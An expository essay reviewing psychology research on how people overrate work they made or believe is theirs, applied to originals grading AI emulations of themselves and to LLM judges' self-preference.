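# Self-serving and egocentric bias when people grade work attributed to themselves

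## What can go wrong when people grade work said to be their own

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge oneself, and whatever counts as one's own, more favourably than the evidence warrants because a favourable verdict is welcome. Egocentric bias is the tendency to give one's own view or contribution too much weight because one knows more about it than about other people's. Psychologists have studied both since at least the 1970s, in people who rate their own traits, divide up credit for joint work or put a price on things they have made. A newer setting is the grading of AI systems that imitate a particular person, where the natural judge is the person being imitated.

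In the grading task, a researcher (the *original*) answers some open questions in their field. An AI system that tries to produce what the researcher would produce (the *emulation*) answers the same questions, and perhaps a few strangers from the field do too. The researcher then grades every answer for quality. If the emulation scores about as high as the original, the people running the test have some reason to let it do research in the original's place, though how much depends on what the grades measure.

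The wish for such systems comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, posted on the forum LessWrong by March 2023, describes scanning the minds of consenting alignment researchers, starting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and running thousands of copies much faster than real time, which might solve alignment in years or even months. Nobody can do this, so the post offers a "poor-man's version", which is to train the best available language model further on everything a person ever wrote, and to repeat this whenever a better model comes out. A commenter proposed a test in which the researcher compares the model's answers with their own and rates how well it substitutes for them.

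The commenter's choice of the researcher as judge is understandable. Some alignment work doesn't need such a judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, had automated researchers look for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and used public benchmarks to score the results. But one use that the LessWrong post imagines is criticism of a research roadmap, and no benchmark exists for that. Few people can follow the argument, and only the researcher knows what he or she would have said. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a later proposal for speeding up alignment research, perhaps a hundredfold, lists as an advantage that sane people would trust their own emulation much more than ChatGPT. They probably would, but that trust may not be justified, and scholars who have judged models of themselves have supplied some evidence on whether it is.

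### Four distortions

Suppose the original grades a paragraph that they believe they wrote. The *label effect* is the change in the grade that this belief causes, with the paragraph held fixed. The belief can be false, so an experimenter can measure the effect by showing a stranger's paragraph to some graders as their own and to others as somebody else's.

The *resemblance effect* is the change in a grade that comes from the work being like the grader's own, whether or not the grader believes it is their own. Even an unsigned answer can share the grader's assumptions, favourite examples and order of argument. Across four studies, Lee Ross, Greene and House found in *The “False Consensus Effect”* that people see responses similar to their own as relatively common, and as revealing relatively little about whoever gave them. Different responses seem more peculiar to them. The studies were not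 about grades, but a grader could easily find a familiar answer sensible and an unfamiliar one a bit eccentric in the same way. Emulations are designed to be familiar. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system that models individual scientists from their papers, stores passages from the papers, summaries of how the scientist's interests shifted, and a graph of the concepts and methods the scientist favours. It is meant to reason in that scientist's style, and the better it does so, the larger the resemblance effect could be.

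People value a thing more because they made it themselves, which psychologists call the *IKEA effect* after the shop whose customers assemble their own furniture. An original who spent two hours on an answer did no work on the emulation's answer, so the effect should count against the emulation. But the effect could also favour the emulation if the original spent a month choosing its training texts and correcting its early drafts. People mostly know what they have made, so they have usually worked on whatever they believe is theirs, but a false attribution can make a grader believe this of work they had no part in.

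People can misgrade their own work without favouring it if they have poor *metacognition*, meaning they are bad at judging the quality of their own thinking or performance. They will overrate some of their answers and underrate others. With an emulation, the problem takes a worse form, the *shared blind spot*. Suppose the original misremembers the conditions of a theorem and has repeated the mistake in six papers. The emulation learns the mistake from the papers and builds an argument on it. When the original checks the work, the theorem matches their memory, so they give the argument a high mark even if they are scrupulously fair.

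Asking graders to watch for these biases is unlikely to help much. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people see biases in others much more than in themselves. Participants who had rated themselves as better than average then insisted that their ratings were accurate.

### Wanting to look good and knowing too much

Self-serving bias comes from a motive to see oneself favorably, while egocentric bias comes from having more access to one's own contributions than to other people's, but the two can look the same from the outside. *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 2013), a chapter first printed decades earlier, begins with two researchers who finish a joint project and have to decide who will be first author. Each may feel entitled to it out of vanity, or because they were present for all of their own late nights and few of the other's.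 One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask about a project that failed. Vain people should claim a smaller share of the failed project, while people who simply remember their own part best should still overstate their share.

Self-enhancement is the general name for judging oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants. Sedikides and Gregg (2008) distinguish between self-enhancement as an observed effect, an ongoing process, a personality trait and an underlying motive. An inflated grade establishes only the observed effect.

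Labeling work as the grader's own biases the grade through what the grader knows as well as through vanity. An author who knows that an unclear sentence is theirs also remembers what they meant by it, and reads that meaning into it. Resemblance to the grader's own work has the same effect. If an emulation of the grader skips a step that the grader always skips, the grader fills it in without noticing, where a stranger would object. Paying graders for accuracy might restrain vanity, but it would leave a good part of the problem in place.

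### A model of the grade

A simple equation puts most of this in one place:

*grade = quality + leniency + (label effect × believed probability that the work is one's own) + (resemblance effect × resemblance) + noise*

Leniency is how generously the grader marks everything. The believed probability and resemblance both run from 0 to 1, and the grader's own work has a resemblance of 1. The two effects are in points on the grading scale, and either could be negative in a person who is hard on themselves. Labour has no term of its own, so in real data its effect will mostly be counted as part of the label effect unless an experimenter separates the two.

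In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) fitted a very similar equation to language models that grade one another's answers. It has terms for each judge's leniency, for the judge's own output, and for output from the same family of models, which is the closest counterpart to resemblance. It also multiplies quality by a sensitivity, which is near 1 when a judge's marks follow quality closely. In one of their illustrations, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the bonus for own work is 0.25, so of two answers that are both worth 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.4. In these terms, poor metacognition means low sensitivity, a lot of noise, or both.

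In this invented example, sensitivity is 1, there is no leniency or noise, the label effect is 2 points, and the resemblance effect is 1.5 points. Of the three answers, the original's own is the worst and a stranger's is the best. *Blind grading* means grading without being told who or what made the work. The last two columns differ in what the original guesses.

| Answer | True quality | Resemblance | Grade with names | Blind, no guess | Blind, wavering between two |
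|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original's own | 6 | 1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Emulation's | 7 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Stranger's | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

When the answers have names on them, the original ranks them in exactly the reverse of the correct order, with their own first and the stranger's last. Without the names, the original's own answer loses its 2 extra points and correctly falls to last place. But the stranger's answer, the best of the three, still ranks second behind the emulation's, because resemblance to the original's work adds 1.2 points to the emulation's answer and only 0.3 to the stranger's.

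That assumes the original doesn't try to guess which answer is theirs. In the last column, they suspect that one of the two familiar answers is theirs and give each a probability of one half. Both answers gain a point, and the stranger's answer is last again. The emulation's answer now scores higher than it did under the emulation's name, because the original thinks they may have written it themselves. The label "your emulation" might also bias the grade, since *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an original will root for their emulation.

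### The self-favouring gap

In a real test, nobody can observe the work's true quality, so researchers have to infer the bias by comparing grades. The two obvious comparisons are whether people rate themselves above others and whether they rate themselves higher than others rate them, and both are wrong. Kwan, John, Kenny, Bond and Robins showed in 2004 that each mixes self-enhancement with something irrelevant. *Self as the Target and the Perceiver* (Kwan, Diaz and colleagues, 2011) repeats the argument with four made-up singers at an audition. Avani thinks that she sang badly and her friends sang worse, but the judges give her 10 out of 10. By the first comparison she flatters herself, and by the second she is too modest. Bharati thinks that everyone was great, herself included, and the judges give her a 6. By the second comparison she is a self-enhancer, though she may just be generous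 to everybody.

Their answer is to split a self-rating into how kindly the person sees people in general, how well others think of the person, and a remainder. Only the remainder is bias. The same reasoning gives the *self-favouring gap*:

*gap = (grader's mark for own work − grader's mark for comparison works) − (other judges' mark for that work − other judges' mark for the comparison works)*

A judge's leniency cancels within each bracket, and the answers' quality cancels when one bracket is subtracted from the other. In the invented example, suppose the other judges score each answer at its true quality and the stranger's answer is the comparison. With names shown, the original prefers their own answer by 1.7 points and the other judges prefer the stranger's by 1.5, so the gap is 3.2. The first simple test would have given only 1.7. The second would have given 3.5, or 4.5 if the original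 marked everything a point too high, though the gap would still be 3.2. Under blind grading, the gap falls to 1.2. The 2-point drop is the label effect, and the remaining 1.2 points are resemblance.

People who use language models as judges also use this subtraction. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on scientists' requests, some of the judges were also among the models being tested, and the strictest judge on the panel was markedly less strict with itself. From its raw marks alone, it would have looked only harsh. The correction can also make an apparent bias disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), nearly every other judge also gave high ratings to the selections of the model with the largest raw preference for its own.

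The measured bias depends heavily on the comparison works. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, uses systems that share a family with none of its judges, so that the other judges' favouritism can't affect the baseline. An emulation is about the least neutral comparison possible. If it replaces the stranger in the example, the blind gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.3, even though the original overrates its own answer by 1.5 points and the emulation's by 1.2. The original looks almost perfectly fair because the subtraction hides most of this overrating. For anyone deciding whether to use the emulation, it is more useful to know how much more the original favours the *emulation* over the stranger than other judges do. Here that figure is 0.9 points, and blind grading doesn't change it.

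The other judges can be wrong as well. One judge in *K-Bench* ranked a model from its own vendor second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* could not determine whether the judge recognised a related model or honestly disagreed about quality. An original who sees merit that others miss would also produce a gap between the grades, without being biased. The opposite failure, in which a shared error leaves no gap, worries me more in a small research field than in a singing contest, because the people competent to check an answer are often the original's colleagues. If they share the original's mistaken belief, they overrate the same answers for the same reason, and subtracting their grades from the original's removes the error along with the quality.

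## Assemblers, folders and painters who overprice what they made

*The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011) measured how much people overvalue what they make, using storage boxes assembled from the same kit. The boxes are identical, so if the person who assembled one values it more than a stranger does, the difference can't come from the box. Research answers are harder to study this way because nobody can observe their true quality.

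### Boxes, cranes and Lego

In the first experiment, 52 students at an American university either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or received a finished one to inspect. Everybody then bid for the box with real money. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. Under this rule, it is best to bid exactly what the box is worth to you, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain. Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.50 for non-builders.

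The storage box was deliberately dull. Builders couldn't customise it, so they weren't paying extra for something that suited their taste, and few people would want to show it off.

In the next experiment, which had 106 participants, beginners folded an origami crane or frog and bid $0.23 on average to keep it. Other people, who knew neither the folder nor the folder's bid, offered $0.05 for the same pieces. A separate group offered $0.27 for cranes and frogs that two experienced research assistants had folded, so the beginners valued their own attempts about as highly as strangers valued expert work.

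To test whether the folders knew their cranes were bad but wanted to keep them anyway, the experimenters had 14 more students fold cranes, bid on them, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 and guessed $0.21. This may be the paper's most important result for grading, because it concerns what the folders believed about their cranes, not just how much they wanted them. If other students would have offered about $0.05, the guess was roughly four times too high. But 14 people is a small sample, and someone with no idea what a paper crane is worth might just repeat their own bid.

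The next experiment used Lego, with 118 students in pairs. Each student had a set of 10 to 12 pieces that made a helicopter, bird, dog or duck, and bid on both their own set and their partner's. Students who had built their set bid $0.84 for it and $0.42 for their partner's. Students who received theirs ready-built bid $0.32 and $0.26, a difference small enough to be chance. If that $0.06 is the value of simply being assigned a set, building it added about $0.36. Students who built their set and then took it apart could have rebuilt it quickly, but they bid $0.43 for it and $0.29 for their partner's, a difference that could also be chance.

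Finally, 39 students worked on an IKEA box, and some had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 and those who stopped bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour makes people value a thing more only if the labour succeeds. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an unfinished box is a slightly worse product for anybody, and nobody bid on an unfinished box that someone else had started.

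Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, tested the idea again with loom bands, bracelets woven from small rubber bands. Barth (2019), in *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior*, reprints the study with the figures for each group. The participants were 103 German students in five groups. Those who picked one of three ready-made bands bid €0.29, while those who wove one from instructions bid €1.65, more than five times as much. The premium for the IKEA box was 63%. Because each of these two loom-band groups had only 19 people, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

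The other three groups wove a band after hearing that a jewellery company would consider the best designs for production. Those who kept their band intact bid €2.06, and those who had to take it apart bid only €0.66, much as with the Lego. But those whom an assistant interrupted halfway still bid €1.53, not significantly less than €2.06 and far more than the bids for ready-made bands. So undoing the work seems to remove most of the effect, but people probably don't have to finish the work to show it.

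### Effort, competence and ownership

One explanation is that people justify their effort by valuing what it produced. If so, they should value a product more when they put more effort into it. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested this in *When and how does labour lead to love?* (2018) with children who built foam monsters.

Children show the effect too. On a five-point scale of smiling and frowning faces, five- and six-year-olds raised their rating of a monster they had built by 0.82 points, and their rating of an identical monster they hadn't built by 0.36. Three- and four-year-olds showed no reliable difference. The older children didn't show the effect after moving a monster around a board game or drawing one, so handling a thing or looking at it closely is not enough to produce it.

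In a study by Marsh and colleagues, 128 children aged five and six either stuck all ten pieces onto a monster or added the last five to a half-finished one. They valued each monster by dividing ten gold coins between it and another toy. Children raised their valuation of their own monster by about one coin but didn't change their valuation of an identical one. Those who had done half the work raised their valuations at least as much as those who had done all of it. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that children may not experience sticking eyes on a monster as effort. Still, the result counts against the idea that people value a thing in proportion to the work they put in.

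Another explanation is that finishing an object makes people feel competent. In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012), people bid $1.20 for a Lego car they had built and $0.57 for one that came ready-built. The builders were prouder of the car and keener to show it off, and these feelings, unlike good mood, statistically accounted for much of the difference in bids.

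That kind of analysis can't show that pride caused the higher bids, so the team also manipulated the need to feel competent. Before being given an IKEA box, some participants wrote about their most important value, which usually makes people feel more secure about themselves. Others wrote about a value they had ranked ninth of eleven. Among those who wrote about the low-ranked value, builders bid $0.72 and non-builders $0.46. In the other group, builders bid slightly less than non-builders. This is the best evidence for the competence explanation, though the difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance.

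Sarstedt and colleagues also measured pride, but it explained nothing. They had asked how accomplished and successful people felt in general, whereas Mochon and colleagues had asked about pride in the car itself, which may be why their results differ. The loom-band bids were associated with a feeling of ownership, measured by students' agreement with statements such as "I feel that this loom band belongs to me." Weavers scored 3.77 on this measure, and people with ready-made bands scored 1.58. This feeling accounted for only part of the difference in bids.

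Legal ownership seems to matter less. Marsh and colleagues told another 64 children that they couldn't keep their monster and that it would go on the wall with other children's. These children still favoured their own monster about as much as children who expected to take theirs home. The public display didn't increase the effect, as it should have if the point of a creation were to impress people. But the children lost the monster and gained an audience at the same time, so the two changes could have cancelled out. They may also have still thought of the monster on the wall as theirs.

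Barth reports an experiment in which customers designed a thermos mug and then saw other customers' feedback on it. Bad feedback reduced how much they would pay for the mug, but they felt just as strongly that it was theirs.

A feeling of ownership fits these results better than the amount of effort does, and competence probably contributes. Marsh and colleagues suggest that a thing people make becomes part of how they see themselves, which would combine ownership and competence, but they had little direct evidence for it. If the bias depended on effort, a researcher who spent ten minutes on an emulation's answer would be almost as impartial as a stranger. But if it depends on ownership, those ten minutes may be enough to bias the researcher, because they may already feel that the answer is theirs.

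### Painters, owners and buyers

People who make things usually own them too, and owners ask more for their possessions than buyers will pay. Buccafusco and Sprigman (2011), in *The Creativity Effect*, tried to separate making from owning with 20 painting students in Chicago. Each student entered a painting in one of two contests, each with ten paintings and a $100 prize for the one a faculty member judged best. The researchers randomly assigned 40 law students to be owners or buyers. They told each owner that one of the paintings was theirs for the contest and that they would get the $100 if it won.

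Painters and owners then named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of the prize, and buyers named the most they would pay for one. A painter who sold the chance would still take the painting home. Since one painting in ten would win, the average chance was worth $10.

| Average answer | Painters | Owners | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for the chance | $74.59 | $40.67 | $17.39 |
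| Estimated chance of winning | 53% | 42% | 32% |
| Rating of the painting's quality | 8.35 | 5.56 | 5.18 |

Owners asked about $23 more than buyers offered, and painters asked about $34 more than owners. Owners rated the paintings' quality only 0.4 points higher than buyers did, while painters rated it 2.8 points higher than owners did. These figures suggest that owning a painting made people reluctant to sell it without much changing their opinion of it, whereas having painted it was associated with a much higher opinion.

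Part of that difference may have nothing to do with bias. The painters were art students who had chosen which painting to enter, and law students may give low marks to student paintings in general. Buccafusco and Sprigman didn't have the painters rate one another's work, so we can't calculate a self-favouring gap. The estimates of winning are more useful, because even somebody who loves all ten paintings has no reason to give any one of them a better than even chance. If ten painters each put their chance at 53%, together they expect about five winners. The buyers expected three, so some of the error is confusion about probability, but the painters were further off.

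Buccafusco and Sprigman attribute the high prices mostly to this optimism. The copyright research centre CREATe argues in *Critiquing Buccafusco & Sprigman’s The Creativity Effect (2011)* that the painters' confidence isn't enough to explain their prices. The table supports this objection. Painters estimated that they had a 53% chance of $100, which is worth $53, but they wanted $75. Owners asked for almost exactly what their own estimates implied.

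The painters' extra $22 remains unexplained. Those who had spent more hours on a painting, or felt more attached to it, didn't ask for more, although a sample of 20 could easily miss a moderate relationship. The painters had also kept their paintings for much longer than the owners had, and people tend to value a possession more the longer they have it. Buccafusco and Sprigman concede that they can't separate the effect of having a painting longer from the effect of having made it.

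In an earlier experiment, the same two researchers used haiku and a $50 prize. Authors asked $20.05 for their chance at the prize and bidders offered $9.21, but authors asked no more than people who had been given a poem. The authors wrote their poems on demand in five to ten minutes, longer than the minute and a half or so that the children spent on their monsters. But the haiku experiment compared authors with owners, whereas most of the experiments with boxes and toys compared makers with people who had neither made nor owned the thing. Some of the apparent effect of making in those experiments may therefore be an effect of owning. A researcher's answer to an open question in their own field is closer to the paintings than to the haiku, because the researcher cares about it and has worked on it for its own sake.

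### From prices to grades

People can put a high price on something without thinking it's good. A father may refuse to sell his daughter's drawing for $100 and still know that it's a poor drawing of a horse. If all the evidence were about prices, an original could overprice their own answers and still mark them fairly.

The painters' quality ratings are the measure closest to a grade, followed by their estimates of how an expert would judge the contest, and then by the origami folders' guesses about other people's bids. Ratings of liking are less like grades than these, but more like grades than prices are. In the first IKEA experiment, the difference between builders and non-builders was about 0.6 standard deviations in bids and about 1 in liking, so the effect was no smaller on the measure that was more like a grade. These results don't prove that a careful academic marking an argument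 against explicit criteria would be as biased as a student valuing a storage box they had built, but they make it hard to dismiss the IKEA effect as mere sentiment.

The IKEA effect counts against the emulation when the original had no hand in its answer, so an emulation that scores as high as the original has done so despite this bias. Mochon and colleagues connect the effect to managers who reject good ideas from outside the company because they sincerely believe their own are better. An original could reject an emulation's better idea in the same way.

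The emulation might even make this bias worse. In one of Mochon and colleagues' experiments, 58% of participants who had failed a set of hard maths problems said they would rather assemble a bookcase themselves than have it arrive assembled, compared with 33% of those who had solved easy problems. People whose confidence has been shaken seem to want evidence that they are good at something. Watching a machine do their job can badly shake people's confidence, and originals might respond by clinging to their own answers, although no one in these experiments faced anything like that. Having originals write about a value important to them before they grade would be a simple precaution, but the evidence that it works comes from one experiment with boxes.

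This changes if the original helped to produce the emulation's answer. The children who completed half-built monsters valued them as much as children who built the whole thing. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, by Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser, reports a later experiment, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis, in which 128 children in Bristol and Pune built monsters either alone or with a classmate. The children raised the value of the monster they had built by 1.06 coins and lowered the value of an identical one by 0.27. Sharing the work made no detectable difference. Of the 64 children who had built a monster alone, 42 liked it better than the identical one, as did 39 of the 64 who had shared the work.

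An original who corrects an emulation's drafts, like anyone who edits machine drafts, is in a similar position to these children and may value the result as if they had written all of it. It is less clear whether choosing the training texts has the same effect, since that helps to make the emulation but not the particular answer. In the experiment with half-built monsters, some children had to give up the monster they had made and received another as a reward. Valuations rose by 0.23 coins among these children and by 0.82 among those who kept the one they had built, though the difference could be chance. If it is real, the effect applies mainly to the particular thing a person worked on, so rewriting a paragraph of the answer should bias an original more than selecting the training texts.

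A test designer can keep the original from helping with the emulation's training, prompts and drafts, or at least record what they did. If the original helped, the IKEA effect may have raised their marks for the emulation, so high marks can't be treated as given in spite of that effect.

### Hiding who made it

Makers can favour their own work in this way only if they know, or think they know, which work is theirs. In the Bristol and Pune experiment, the experimenter had to tell each child "this is the one you built", because the monsters were otherwise too easy to mix up. Without that reminder, a child who lost track would have had no reason to prefer either monster. Similarly, blind graders have no such reason to favour their own answers if they really can't tell which ones are theirs.

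Unlike objects built from identical kits, research answers differ from one another. An original who spent two hours on an answer last week will probably remember the example in the second paragraph, even with their name removed. They will then favour their own answer while the people running the test believe that the grading was blind. These experiments don't show how much an emulation would gain if the original mistook its answer for their own, because the makers had done the work and also knew they had. Separating the effect of doing the work from the effect of believing you did it requires changing the name on identical work.

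The work could also affect the grades even if people don't recognise their own answers. Someone who spends two hours on a question usually forms an opinion about the answer, and may then prefer any unsigned answer that agrees with it. The labour would then affect the grade through the answer's resemblance to their own view. The foam monster experiments give only a hint of a similar effect. In the first experiment, children who had built a monster raised their ratings of both it and its identical copy by more than they did after playing the board game. When Marsh and colleagues repeated the building task with drawing as the comparison, the copy's rating hardly rose.

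## The same work judged under one's own name and under another's

The simplest way to measure the label effect is to change only whose work people think they are judging. Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017) did this in *The SPOT Effect* with a theory about which of two imaginary alien species preyed on the other. Some participants read that the theory was theirs, and others read that it was Alex's or nobody's in particular. They all saw the evidence one item at a time and judged after each item how likely the theory was to be true. Participants who were told the theory was their own thought it more likely to be true, even though they had not worked on it and had no reason to care about it.

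The effect was small. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) quotes differences of 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations, which would put the average person judging "their own" theory at about the 60th percentile of people judging someone else's. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, thought the practical implications were probably limited. But only a few words in the instructions linked these people to the theory, a much weaker link than a researcher has to a theory they have defended for ten years.

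Gregg and colleagues also found no relation between the effect and any of four measures of self-enhancement. If that holds for research answers, a test designer can't find unbiased graders by screening out people who score high on such measures.

### One's own record under a stranger's name

In *The “Better Than Myself Effect”*, Alicke, Vredenburg and colleagues (2001) asked people to estimate how often they showed traits such as cooperativeness when they had the chance, and then to rate themselves on those traits. About six weeks later, the same people rated the average peer after seeing estimates that supposedly came from their peers but were really their own. They consistently rated themselves more favourably than the peer, even though the figures were the same for both. The result was the same when the supposed peer was one randomly selected person.

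Bell, Burkley and Bock (2018), in *Examining the asymmetry in judgments of racism in self and others*, repeated this with less flattering material. Early in the semester, 99 students marked which of 46 behaviours they had ever engaged in. Thirty of these were questionably racist, such as laughing at a joke about Asian people. Months later, each student read their own responses, presented as another student's, and rated both that student and themselves against the average student. They rated themselves as less racist than the supposed other student, who had done the same things. Two further experiments, which varied social pressure and what participants heard about other people's views, gave the same result. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign of a general habit of seeing oneself positively, since social pressure should have changed the ratings if participants had specifically wanted not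 to look racist.

These experiments hold the evidence fixed, but people rating themselves know much more than that evidence. They may remember why they avoided somebody, or they may ignore the list and go by their general idea of themselves. Williams and Gilovich (2012), in *The better-than-my-average effect*, tested whether people judge themselves by their best performances and others by their average ones. An original who thinks this way would treat a weak answer of their own as unusual and a weak answer from the emulation as typical.

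The better-than-myself effect could also arise without vanity. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, point out that people believe they are better than others on easy tasks and worse on difficult ones, and explain both by people having better information about themselves. Someone who knows that they cooperate 80% of the time might reasonably suspect that a stranger who reports 80% is exaggerating, and so rate the stranger closer to the middle.

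A grader has less room for this when marking a paragraph, because the whole paragraph is on the page. But people testing an emulation may be tempted to ask the original how good a researcher the emulation is, or how well it could stand in for them. Because those questions are about a trait, the original would compare everything they know about themselves with a few pages of text, so it is safer to ask them to grade each answer.

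### Arguments returned to their authors

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) came closer to grading in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, where people evaluated arguments they had written a few minutes earlier. In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five logic problems, choosing among five possible answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw all five problems again, each with an answer and an explanation from "another participant", and could change their own answer.

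On the fourth problem, the experimenters falsely told each person that they had given a different answer, and presented the person's real answer and explanation as the other participant's. When the experimenters described the trick at the end, 53% of people claimed to have noticed it, though only about a third of those could identify which problem it involved. Among the people who hadn't noticed, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones.

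A second experiment, with 174 people, also recorded how they treated the answer while they still knew it was theirs. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, and then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. The trick came after that. The overall rejection rate was 58%, and these are the figures for the people who missed the trick:

| How often people abandoned the answer | Valid | Invalid |
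|---|---|---|
| While justifying it as their own | 24% | 20% |
| When they saw it as somebody else's | 43% | 69% |

People were no more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one when they saw it as their own. When they thought it was someone else's, they became harsher and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being labelled as their own helped valid answers by about 19 percentage points and invalid ones by about 49, so the effect was not the fixed bonus assumed in the earlier model of the grade. If grades behave the same way, people will overrate their own worst answers the most.

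The figures don't measure the label effect alone, though. The trick changed both whose argument people thought they were reading and which conclusion they thought they held, so the argument now contradicted them. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect their evaluations. If disagreement is what makes people careful, an original will be lenient towards any argument for a conclusion they already hold. That would include most of what a good emulation writes, whether or not it has a name on it.

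The comparison between valid and invalid arguments also has a problem, because anyone whose real answer was wrong was told they had given the right one. They could therefore reject their own argument just by recognising a better answer. In the first experiment, the share of correct answers among people who didn't notice the trick rose from 41% to 62%. Rejecting 56% of the arguments at random would still have raised it to about 51%.

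Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of these people may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had solved the problem noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. A researcher who has spent an afternoon on an answer probably resembles the people who noticed, whom the main results exclude. So the experiments are good evidence that people can find faults in their own arguments once they stop thinking of them as theirs, but the 56% is little help in estimating how many extra marks researchers give work because it carries their name.

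### Discounting other people's opinions

People also favour their own view when there are no arguments to read. When they revise an estimate after seeing someone else's, they usually move only a little. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this *egocentric discounting*. Researchers measure it by the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|*

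If you guess that a country's life expectancy is 60, hear someone else's guess of 80 and settle on 65, you have given the advice a weight of 0.25. People usually give advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, describes averaging the two guesses, which means a weight of 0.5, as usually the most successful strategy.

The best-known explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the other person's. Even a modest person would then favour their own guess, just as a judge favours the side that has presented evidence. If this were the whole explanation, the original should have much less cause to discount the emulation's answer when grading it, because that answer comes with its reasons written out.

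Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this explanation with the idea that people overrate their own ability, and found that neither adequately accounts for the discounting. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

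In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people favour their own view because they remember the reasons for it. Participants guessed the life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each guess next to another participant's. For one country, the estimates were switched, so that the number described as their own was arbitrary and the "advice" was their real guess. If they were relying on remembered reasons, they should have moved most of the way to the advice. Those who missed the switch moved 39% of the way on average, giving more weight to a number they had never chosen than to their own guess.

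Participants did move further than the 23% they moved for the other countries. Trouche and colleagues suggest this is because people find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. In the next experiment, both numbers were guesses the person had made, but for different countries, so both were familiar. The weight participants gave the advice fell to 0.26, compared with 0.20 on ordinary questions. An emulation that repeats its original's favourite claims could benefit from familiarity in the same way.

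People discounted the advice just as much when the experimenters told them to answer as quickly as possible, which left little time to invent new reasons for whichever number they thought was theirs. This is decent evidence that people can favour an opinion without having reasons for it. It is weaker evidence about researchers, because someone guessing the life expectancy in Brazil has few reasons for their guess, while a researcher may remember dozens for their view, including objections they considered and never wrote down.

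Trouche and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries that separated the true source of an opinion from its label. Judges combined forecasts from four advisers. One forecast was either the judge's own earlier forecast or another person's, and the experimenters labeled it as either the judge's own or someone else's.

| True source | Called the judge's own | Called somebody else's |
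|---|---|---|
| The judge | more weight | more weight |
| Somebody else | more weight | less weight |

Either the label or the content alone was enough to get the extra weight, and having both added nothing. The model of the grade, by contrast, adds the label effect to the resemblance effect. If grades followed this table, taking the original's name off their own answer wouldn't lower its grade, and an emulation that reproduced the original's opinion closely enough would get the full benefit without any label. In the life expectancy experiments, however, people favored a number labeled as their guess over their real guess. These results are compatible if familiar content gets the benefit only when nothing else in front of the grader carries the grader's name.

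It is debatable whether egocentric discounting is an error. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, part of a thesis on advice, argues that people would do better in these experiments if they took more advice, but that outside the laboratory too much trust can be very harmful. Trouche and colleagues think that people may have evolved to discount what others tell them by default, since other people's interests rarely match their own fully. That would make discounting a sensible habit, but it could still lead a grader to mark a good answer from an emulation too low.

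An original could grade the emulation's answers to some questions before writing their own, which may reduce the discounting. Yaniv (2012) attributes the discounting to the opinions people already hold, and Trouche and colleagues cite a demonstration that people weigh others' opinions with little bias if they haven't yet formed their own. Grading first would help less on questions the original has been thinking about for years.

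### Whether a name changes the grade or the reading

Graders who know they are adding points for a name could, in principle, subtract them. In *A rose by any other name*, Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues (2012) investigated whether people judging poems know they are doing this. They took eight poems by four celebrated Israeli poets and wrote an imitation of each, spending little more than 10 to 15 minutes on each. Then they asked 281 students to rate real or fake poems from 0 to 100, under either a famous name or an invented one.

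Poems credited to a famous name averaged 76, and poems credited to an invented name averaged 70. The real poems and the imitations both averaged 73. When other students saw each real poem next to its imitation, they picked the real one 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The researchers tested whether people privately found the poems mediocre and added points to seem cultivated. They used a short poem by Yehuda Amichai, perhaps the country's favourite poet. Readers who didn't know the author gave it 54, and readers who did gave it 63. Another group rated it without his name, then learned that he had written it and guessed how readers who knew this would rate it. If people knowingly add about 9 points for Amichai, this group should have guessed about 9 points above their own rating. They had given the poem 47 and guessed 80, a difference of 33 points.

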